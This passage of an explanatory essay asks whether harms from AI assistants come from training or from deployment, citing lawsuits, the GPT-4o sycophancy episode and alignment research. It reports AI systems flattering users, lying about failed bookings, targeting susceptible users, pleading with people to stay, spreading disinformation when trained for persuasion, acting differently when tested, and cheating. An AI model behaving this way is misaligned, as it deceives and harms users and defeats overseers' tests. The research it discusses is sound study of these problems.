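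But he would have to know to look at the figures for rent and diners, whereas a chatbot lets him start with "I hate my job". Losing that starting point would be the main drawback of the alternatives. Ghosh and colleagues accept that conversation helps some people with disabilities, language learners and people who find ordinary software hard to use, and say they object to its dominance rather than its existence. They do not report an experiment comparing the same model in a chat window and in another interface, which would be the obvious way to measure both the harm of chat and the loss from replacing it.

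The dispute also depends on how the technology is described. If an AI assistant is by definition a program that answers requests in ordinary language, a program controlled by sliders is a different kind of tool rather than a safer assistant. A harm caused by conversation itself could then be inherent in assistants but not in all software built on language models.

### What American courts ask about design

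American product liability law has long dealt with a similar distinction. The rules vary by state, but a person injured by a product can often win by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the danger. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, set out this test in 1998. The alternative must be feasible, and a court weighs its added cost and any loss of usefulness. The plaintiff therefore has to show something close to a contingent harm.

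The institute's 1965 summary described products at the other extreme, which it called unavoidably unsafe. Its main example was the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause severe injuries but protected people from a disease that is almost always fatal. The maker of such a product can avoid strict liability, which applies even when no one was careless, if it prepares the product properly and warns of the danger. Courts have applied this exception mainly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices.

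A judge applying these rules would not need to decide whether a harm came from training or from deployment. A new system prompt and a retrained model can both count as alternative designs, although retraining costs much more. How the product is described also matters in court. A fixed roof would make a convertible safer in a crash, but the manufacturer can answer that the car would no longer be a convertible. The owner of a companion app might similarly argue that a version that refuses to play a romantic partner is no longer a companion app.

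The best-known lawsuit over a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought against the company behind Character.ai. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with the app's characters. That October, she sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida, alleging among other things that the app's design was defective and that it lacked adequate warnings. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims. Google said it had not designed or run the app.

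In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction resembles the one between a product and its model's words, but it may be hard to apply when the alleged defect is that a character habitually pleads with users to stay.

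Garcia could have pointed to several alternative designs, including age checks, time limits, and characters that let people leave. In November 2025, Character.ai stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a later improvement like this to prove that the earlier design was defective, but can use it to show that a change was feasible if the company disputes that. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered any of this.

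Florida does not always require an alternative design. Its supreme court held in 2015 that a plaintiff can instead show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The experiments on goodbyes suggest a weakness in that test, because ordinary consumers may object least to the most effective tactic, the promise of "one more thing". De Freitas and colleagues asked people whether a company should be liable for harm that its companion's reply caused. Average agreement was 58 out of 100 after the neutral goodbye, 64 after the promise of "one more thing", and 76 after the character grabbed the user's arm. The difference between 58 and 64 could be due to chance.

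Other families have sued OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued in a California court, claiming that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI had failed to warn of the danger. OpenAI denied liability, saying that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In November 2025 the plaintiffs in seven more California suits alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged suicide or delusions, and that OpenAI had released the model behind it after too little testing.

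If a court applied the design tests to ChatGPT, the answer might depend on the harm. If ChatGPT had encouraged a user's delusions, a plaintiff could propose a model that challenges such beliefs, or a product that interrupts long conversations and refers people to help. In a suit over false medical advice, OpenAI could argue that no useful assistant is free of error, and no existing one is. But current models differ so widely in how often they make confident errors that OpenAI would struggle to show that any particular rate was unavoidable. Even if a court extended the exception for unavoidably unsafe products to software, OpenAI would still have to show that it had given proper warnings, and Adam Raine's parents dispute that it did.

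## How business pressure reaches into training

A judge can treat a system prompt and a trained model as separate design choices, but they affect each other inside a company because the way people use a product helps determine how the next model behaves. If a company trains on its users' thumbs-up clicks, those clicks become part of the reward. If it gives two candidate models to different users and keeps the one that brings more of them back, it is choosing everyone's model by a measure of commercial success.

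A comparison of products can miss harms that a deployment choice causes through later training. Suppose a company gives its chatbot a friendlier voice, the voice attracts people who enjoy praise, and the company trains its next model on their clicks, which makes that model praise more. An experiment that adds the voice to the old model might find no harm, because the harm appears in the next model.

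### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case. The company published two accounts of it. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times investigation, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in one model. In April it added the signal from users' clicks along with other changes, including changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and it blames the combination for weakening the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

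An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Let *w* be the weight on clicks:

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{clicks}}$$

Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on clicks. If clicks have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer's overall advantage is 3*w* − 1. It trails by 0.4 points when clicks have a weight of 20% and leads by 0.2 when they have a weight of 40%. Preference optimization amplifies whatever earns more reward, so training would reduce flattery in the first case and increase it in the second.

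According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their preferences. Early versions trained heavily on this data improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked GPT-4o, so engineers kept using the preference data in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

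According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers then chose which version to release by making many candidates, keeping the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and trying those on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of the winning version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to return to it the next day. Return rates had become an important measure under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who said that hiring a firm to track usage in early 2023 had been controversial inside the company.

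The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, in which hands-on testers worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, the company released the model because the users who tried it had responded well.

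The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

The restored model, a March version called GG, was among those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to it anyway because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

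| Step | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward | Training signal |
| Letting the primary reward count for less | Training signal |
| Changing what ChatGPT remembers about a user | Product, and training if the model learned to use memory differently |
| Testing candidates without a test for sycophancy | Choice of model |
| Preferring the candidate that users returned to | Choice of model |
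| Releasing it despite the testers' doubts | Choice of model |
| Rewriting the system prompt on Sunday | Product |
| Restoring GG | Choice of model |

None of these steps changed the mathematical form of the objective. How much each step contributed is less clear. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account a few days later attributed it to several changes, and called this an early assessment. Employees told the Times that they had traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. To measure each change's effect, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and its accounts report no such test.

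Choosing between candidates can increase flattery even when nobody trains on clicks. Suppose a company picks the candidate with the highest return rate out of *N*, and that flattery and return rates both follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. The average rise in flattery is

$$\Delta = \rho\, m_N\, \sigma$$

where σ is the standard deviation of flattery among the candidates and $m_N$ is the average height of the best of *N* draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.16 for five candidates. With a correlation of 0.5, one choice among five raises flattery by 0.58 standard deviations. Five such updates, each starting from the last winner and offering the same spread of candidates, would raise it by 2.9. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, though nobody outside the company knows how strongly flattery and return rates were correlated among its candidates.

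OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It could have added these tests sooner, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't be used to estimate how much damage HH did, because it was available for only a few days and the reporters had no comparison group. But they show why it mattered that OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress at the time.

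### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied how training on user feedback changes a model's behavior. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Simulated users talked to it and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings, collected new conversations from the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

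They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about a personal problem, as with a therapist | Support for a harmful wish, such as to drink or gamble | To encourage it |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
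| Advice on trying something risky | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful. Models trained with a different algorithm did too, though more slowly and less reliably. This suggests that the problem came from the ratings rather than the form of the objective.

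In the most troubling version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies in the therapy-like conversations. The model learned to encourage those users' bad habits and to treat nearly everyone else properly. The arithmetic of the objective explains why such a small group can be enough. If *s* is the share of susceptible users, the average reward is

$$J = (1-s)\,J_{\text{others}} + s\,J_{\text{susceptible}}$$

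A model that could not tell gamblers from other users would have to treat everyone alike, and encouraging gambling would please 2 users in a hundred and displease the other 98. If the model can tell them apart, it can maximize its score with each group separately. The gamblers' share of users, *s*, then does not affect which reply scores highest with either group, although a very small group provides few examples to learn from.

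In the experiment, the model could identify susceptible users from background notes that described them as, for example, easily persuaded. It also targeted such users when the notes did not mention gullibility. A commercial assistant's memory could supply similar clues. Paid raters are usually harder to exploit individually because the model has no information about the person who will rate its answer. A company that replaces raters' judgments with its users' clicks therefore adds a risk, even if both groups like flattery equally.

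Williams and colleagues tried two obvious precautions, and neither worked well. They first added standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but this barely reduced the harm in the therapy-like conversations. It also raised the model's scores on public safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started asking whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather.

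The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm, so the study shows the effects of training on such ratings but doesn't measure how many real people would give them. They acknowledge that the risky-advice setting was unrealistic. When they used longer conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly.

Even so, the 2% result is relevant to how companies interpret their own data. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. If a candidate model harmed only that group, the average thumbs-up rate in an A/B test would barely change.

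### Training to win customers, votes and attention

Companies also train models for clients who want to sell things or win elections. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when such models are trained on an audience's choices. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

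For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people, each with a life story, who picked the message they preferred. In the simpler of two methods, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the majority's choices with ordinary cross-entropy. They tested it on 1,024 new items per task and had GPT-4o check its messages for harmful content. The table gives the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after this training.

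| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

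Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The false claims were often small. In one sales pitch, a model invented a silicone case for a watch, and in one post, a model raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. The second method also trained the model to predict the simulated people's reasons for their choices. With this method, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, and disinformation rose to 4.8% of posts, a 188.6% increase, from about 17 posts to 49.

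Several details weaken the claim that models become less honest as they become more successful. In the table, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half, but only from about 9 pitches to 15, and its sales barely changed. Llama's disinformation in posts fell while its engagement rose. El and Zou also pair figures from different training runs in their abstract. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from one method and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing from the other, while the election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation.

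The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, populism still rose by 19% on average and misrepresentation by 18%, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%. Counting populism as a harm is debatable, since a candidate may sincerely hold populist views.

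The gain in persuasion seems to carry over to people. Real participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the rate among simulated buyers. But neither group could check whether a watch case was really silicone. The experiment shows how training on an audience's first impressions can make a model less truthful, but it leaves out some of the consequences of lying in a real market, where customers can return a product, write an angry review or sue. A company that trained on returns as well as purchases might get a more truthful model.

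El and Zou also tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election material, but OpenAI's service rejected the job. They found no similar restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Advertising in assistants

Advertising could strengthen these pressures because it ties income directly to use. Microsoft put ads in its Copilot assistant before ChatGPT had any (Forrester, *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI launched its ad platform in February 2026, starting with US users of ChatGPT's free version and an $8-a-month subscription. By October, the platform had more than 100,000 advertisers and covered 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

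ChatGPT's advertising income is growing quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported a pace of $1 billion a year at the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the pace had reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though a shopping peak is a poor guide to a whole year. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* implies total revenue of about $20 billion in 2025, so most of the company's money still comes from other sources.

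In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design that supports the first promise, in which a separate system searches for suitable ads and a separately trained model nominates candidates.

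But advertising could still affect answers through the choice of model. *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, says that OpenAI matches ads to the conversation and lets advertisers pay for views or valid clicks. A supplier of restaurant ovens could ask to appear in conversations about opening a restaurant. A man who wants to sell his house to open one is more likely to click on that ad if ChatGPT has just called his plan courageous. If OpenAI compared two candidate models partly by their advertising income, it might choose the more encouraging one, even though no advertiser had influenced any answer. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it does this.

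The promise about time spent also doesn't rule out trying to get people to come back every day, and OpenAI reports its daily and weekly users as signs of success.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept clearly separate from an assistant's responses create an incentive to keep people talking, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic keeps Claude free of ads and earns its revenue from subscriptions and business contracts. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in it and ran a Super Bowl campaign against ads in AI. It has also left open the possibility of changing its policy.

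Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI when the ads arrived, is concerned about the company's strategy because people have confided so much in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). She does not object to ads in principle. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports that she compared OpenAI with Facebook, which made strong promises about users' data and weakened them as its advertising business grew. That history is a reason to watch whether OpenAI keeps its promises, but it does not show that the company has broken them.

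Public information as of December 2026 covers how OpenAI chooses and sells ads, but not whether ad income has changed its models. The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flattering about ten months before it first showed ads, so the flattery did not depend on having advertisers.

### Does competition leave companies a choice?

Some people conclude that no company could resist these pressures for long. This is a claim of practical necessity, like the claim that railways needed a hierarchy of managers, and it rests on three premises:

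1. Users reward flattery with good ratings and return visits.
2. A company that flatters less loses many of them to competitors.
3. A company that loses them cannot afford to keep running a competitive assistant.

The first premise has good support. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering chatbot, and HH won its A/B test. Fortune (2026) reported that some users were still attached enough to GPT-4o to protest when OpenAI announced it would retire the model in February 2026.

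But the same users may want different things over time. Many objected to HH within days of its release, and OpenAI withdrew it before anyone could learn whether they would leave. Users also complain about things that have little to do with praise. Platformer observed that users in Altman's question sessions seemed most upset about needless refusals. OpenAI said that its GPT-5.2 model refused fewer harmless requests while responding better to people in distress, so a company can sometimes make an assistant both safer and more pleasant to use.

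GPT-5 provides a rough test of the second premise. When OpenAI made it the default in August 2025, it was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users called it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and pointed them to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly".

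OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but Palazzolo and Drew, in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*, reported a record 910 million for ChatGPT, and by August 2026 OpenAI claimed more than a billion. Nobody can say how much of the shortfall came from GPT-5's manner, because rivals were also improving their products. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and delayed work on advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Competition thus led the company to postpone one source of pressure, although the push for a more popular chatbot may have increased another.

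OpenAI also went ahead with retiring GPT-4o. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, so the loss was small, but they were among those most attached to the product. Newer models had additional safeguards meant to discourage such attachment.

The third premise is the weakest, because an assistant can earn money without maximizing the number of people who chat with it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business markets. Flattery is probably worth less in coding than in a conversation about a quarrel, because a programmer soon discovers whether praised code works. Subscriptions still leave an incentive to please, because subscribers can cancel, and the same report mentions that OpenAI has had difficulty keeping them.

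Nor would a company become frank just by escaping the market, since Yang and colleagues found flattery in a nonprofit's assistants too.

OpenAI removed the HH version, later introduced a less validating model, and stayed in business, so competition did not make HH's level of flattery unavoidable. We don't know whether a popular chatbot could survive with no flattery, because no company has tried to sell one on that scale. The pressure to flatter also returned within months of GPT-5's release, so a company that resists it once may have to resist it again at every update.

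How necessary it seems to make an assistant less frank depends on what counts as a working product. If the assistant only has to cover its costs, a frank one sold to businesses might qualify. If it has to gain 5% more daily users by December, fewer frank versions will qualify, but OpenAI's managers chose that target and could have chosen a different one.

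## Arguments that alignment cannot remove these harms

A company with no commercial reason to flatter its users would still have to make its models behave well, and some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that alignment can do this. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that nobody can check whether alignment has worked. Other critics object that developers aim at the wrong standard, that harm depends on more than the model, or that people wrong themselves by treating a chatbot as a person, however well it behaves. Each of these arguments would apply to many harms at once, unlike the bound on hallucination, Resnik's argument about prejudice, or the claim that competition forces companies to flatter users.

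### Two meanings of "fix"

Fixing a harm can mean removing it entirely or reducing it to a level that the people exposed to it could reasonably accept. Suppose people ask an assistant ten million questions about medicines every day, and one answer in 100,000 is dangerous. That makes 100 dangerous answers a day. If better training lowers the rate to one in ten million, about one a day remains. The training has prevented 99% of the harm but has not removed it. Whether people should accept the rest depends on how serious it is, who suffers it, and what advice they would have had without the assistant.

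Tests can support a claim of reduction but never a claim of removal. If a model gets through *n* tests without a failure, its true failure rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of such a clean run:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Longrightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean tests, the rate of dangerous answers could still be one in a thousand, which is 10,000 a day in the example. Ruling out a rate above one in ten million would take about 30 million clean tests, and no number of tests could show that the rate is zero.

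Safety rules for airliners also allow some risk of a crash. Engineers must show that a failure that would bring down the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could fly the three billion hours of tests needed to show this, so engineers also rely on backup systems and on what they know about the parts.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Arvan argues that no one can know this.

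### Whether anyone can check

Arvan summarizes his case in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article from January 2025. It has four premises:

1. People can put a language model into a practically unlimited number of situations.
2. Researchers can observe it in only a tiny share of them, whether they study its answers or its internal workings.
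3. Whatever they observe will fit an aligned rule of behaviour, but it will also fit endlessly many misaligned rules that differ only in situations nobody has tested.
4. Nothing except such observations could show which rule the model has learned.

He concludes that researchers cannot know whether a model is aligned until it misbehaves. One rule in his example is to tell people the truth. Another is to tell the truth until midnight on 1 January 2026, when the model gains power over humanity, and then to lie. Everything a model did in 2025 would fit both rules. That date has passed, but the argument works equally well with any later date.

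The example adapts a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Goodman invented the colour "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that Goodman's only reason to prefer "green" was that people already classify things that way. W. V. Quine later suggested that evolution may have fitted our sense of similarity to the world.

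Goodman's riddle applies to every prediction, including predictions about bridges, medicines and friends. It also applies to Arvan's own proposal to control AI as societies control people, with incentives, deterrence and police. Any evidence that deterrence works on a model would also fit the rule "obey until midnight, then stop". People still rely on bridges and medicines despite this general doubt, so it is not by itself a reason to give up on alignment.

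Arvan could answer that models are stranger than bridges or friends, and some evidence supports this. Changes to a picture that are too slight for a person to notice can alter how an image classifier labels it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* raises the possibility that such cases reveal a way of generalizing that people might have adopted but did not. If so, a model may not have learned to generalize in the way that seems natural to us. But this concern is about how neural networks happen to work, which researchers can investigate.

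*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes a more precise argument, which assumes only that a model can detect some sign that it is being tested. Two models could then behave identically in every test but differently elsewhere, and passing the tests would not reveal which one a developer has. To prove that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. It complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but not reliably when the prompt only implied one. Santos-Grueiro trained it to do this, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

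He also stresses that tests remain informative. An invented example shows how much depends on whether the model recognizes every one of them. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a model is frank with everyone, or that it is frank in tests it recognizes and flatters half the time otherwise. If the two-faced model would recognize every test, a hundred clean results leave the odds exactly where they were. If it would miss one test in ten, it would flatter in 5% of tests, and its chance of a clean run is

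$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

The developer can then be more than 99% sure that the model is not two-faced in this way. Disguised tests are therefore much more useful than obvious ones, and the models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested for bias failed to notice most of the disguised ones. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* recommends combining tools that examine a model's internal workings with severe tests in many realistic settings. A severe test is one that a model would probably fail if it had the fault in question.

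This lack of certainty therefore does not rule out reducing the harms. Flattery and invented citations are also easier to study than a plot to seize power, because they are common and visible. A company can count them in a sample of real conversations, without guessing how behaviour in a laboratory will carry over. It can establish that the rate of flattery this month was 5% rather than 50%, although it cannot exclude a hidden rule that takes effect next year.

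Arvan assumes that people may use a general-purpose model for anything and that its misbehaviour will be discovered too late. The second assumption fits a seizure of power better than it fits flattery, though a single conversation can also do permanent damage. If a company limits a model to a few tasks, monitors it after release and can withdraw it within a day, much of his argument no longer applies. Millière argues in *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) that models are open to manipulation because they learn what to do from the instructions in their prompts. Limiting the task helps here too, since users have few ways to manipulate a model through an app with five buttons and no text box.

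### Whose preferences an assistant should satisfy

If researchers could verify a model's behaviour perfectly, they would still have to decide what behaviour to look for. Many developers have told their raters to prefer answers that are helpful, harmless and honest, a standard that researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, argue roughly as follows:

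1. Preference optimization fits a model to the choices its raters make under these criteria.
2. The criteria are vague, and they conflict with one another.
3. The raters do not represent everyone the model affects.
4. People's values differ and change, so no set of ratings could represent them for good.

A model could therefore satisfy its raters completely and still not be aligned with anything that deserves the name "human values".

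Some of the evidence for the second premise comes from the developers. Bai and colleagues, who applied the criteria at Anthropic, mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They asked which of two answers was less harmful, so workers could pick one even when both did harm. Wu and Aji found that people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The criteria can also conflict. An assistant that avoids every sensitive subject may refuse to tell a story about a trans person, and the refusal can itself suggest that such people are not fit to mention.

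Raters also have a reason to hide their own views. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite research suggesting that raters try to guess what their employers, who are mostly American or at least Western, want to see.

Preference optimization can suppress the replies a minority prefers even when every rater is sincere, so better recruitment would not solve all of this. Suppose 60% of people would choose a gentle reply to the man with the restaurant and 40% a frank one, and the reference model gives each equally often. The Bradley–Terry formula then assigns the gentle reply 0.41 more reward. The table shows how often the trained model gives each reply at different strengths of optimization.

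| Strength (1/β) | Gentle reply | Frank reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

At strength 10, 40% of people get the answer they wanted about 2% of the time. A company could let each user choose a tone, but the man with the restaurant might choose the gentle one and lose his house.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target, even if a developer could collect everyone's. A choice between two answers does not reveal the values behind it, and some values may not be comparable on a common scale. They propose aligning an assistant with norms that suit its social role and that the people affected could agree on. Human advisers already work under such norms. In many countries, a financial adviser must find out how much a client can afford to lose before recommending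 an investment, even if the client would rather hear their plan praised.

The main reply to the argument is that this proposal replaces one method of alignment with another. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues call feedback training "deeply insufficient" as a means to safety, but they do not reject it, and they grant that it has improved models in various ways. Some harms also do not depend on the disputed values. People who disagree about religion, politics and manners can still agree that a lawyer who asks for a precedent should not get an invented one. Flattery is harder to agree on, because some people want comfort and know that they are getting it.

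However, who chooses the norms is a political question that no change of training method can settle. Someone has to write the rules, and "a norm that everyone affected could accept" may turn out to be a norm that a company's staff thinks those people would accept. The argument therefore refutes the claim that a model is aligned with humanity because its raters liked it.

They go too far when they also claim that a model cannot express honest uncertainty because it has no access to its own workings. A system can estimate its uncertainty without introspection, as Kalai and colleagues showed by having models compare two of their own answers.

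The argument depends on the assumption that one assistant, trained on one pool of ratings, serves everyone. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues attribute part of the problem to this generality, which they describe using safety engineer Nancy Leveson's phrase "the curse of flexibility". When software can do almost anything, nobody can say exactly what it should do. For example, agreeing with the user is right in some conversations and dangerous in others. A tool that a bank offers only to people who want a business loan handles a much narrower range of conversations, and the bank, its customers and a regulator could write down most of what it should do.

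### Whether safety belongs to the model

Even if a company has an agreed standard, it might be wrong to expect a model to meet it alone. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an answer does harm depends on who receives it, for what purpose and with what other protections. The model often has no information about these things, and training changes only the model. For example, an email urging someone to click a link could have the same text whether it is marketing or fraud. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in the software that scans incoming mail.

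The experiment with two GPT-4 tutors in Turkey supports these arguments, since the same model lowered exam scores in one product and left them unchanged in the other. But their premise that the model lacks the necessary information does not hold for every harm. Training governs how a model responds to its input, which includes the company's instructions as well as the user's words. A developer can therefore train a model to refuse a system prompt that tells it to plead with users who want to leave.

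| Harm | What the model would need to know | Does the conversation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a reckless plan | The plan, and any instruction to stay upbeat | Usually |
| Pleading with someone who says goodbye | The goodbye, and any instruction to prevent it | Yes |
| Doing a pupil's exercises | That the user is practising for an exam | Sometimes |
| Rejecting an applicant over a few points | The employer's cutoff score | Rarely |
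| Fifty people opening the same restaurant | What other users heard | No |

Training can do most about the harms at the top of the table, while those at the bottom need a decision by the employer or the company that runs the product. Even for the harms at the top, somebody has to specify which instructions are harmful, since "be encouraging" is a sensible instruction for an assistant that coaches runners. A company that downloads a model's weights can also retrain the model to follow harmful instructions.

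Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted part of this reply. In a 2023 essay with the philosopher Seth Lazar, they argued that alignment protects people against accidental harm but does little against determined misuse. Most of the harms in this dispute are accidental in that sense, because they happen to people using an assistant for ordinary purposes.

How much a developer can expect from training also depends on whether good behaviour spreads beyond the training examples, and two statements from Anthropic seem to conflict on this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. After a model practised advising people on ethical dilemmas, it almost stopped misbehaving in a test where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's written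 account of how Claude should act and why. But Jack Lindsey wrote in the interpretability team's update on its priorities (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The statements are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over surprisingly far, but they also found an example of what Lindsey describes, in which training on cases that resembled the test raised scores on that test without improving the results of separate audits. Lindsey's remark is a broader judgement about how such efforts tend to turn out. A research team has some reason to emphasize unsolved problems when it explains its priorities, but a company gains little by admitting that its training often works only narrowly. His judgement should count for more than the experiments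 when someone is deciding whether to drop a product's other safeguards. A fictional dilemma is also very different from a system prompt instructing a companion to make users feel guilty.

Bad behaviour learned in training can also generalize. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The main difficulty seems to be that developers cannot yet predict which learned behaviours will generalize, rather than that none do.

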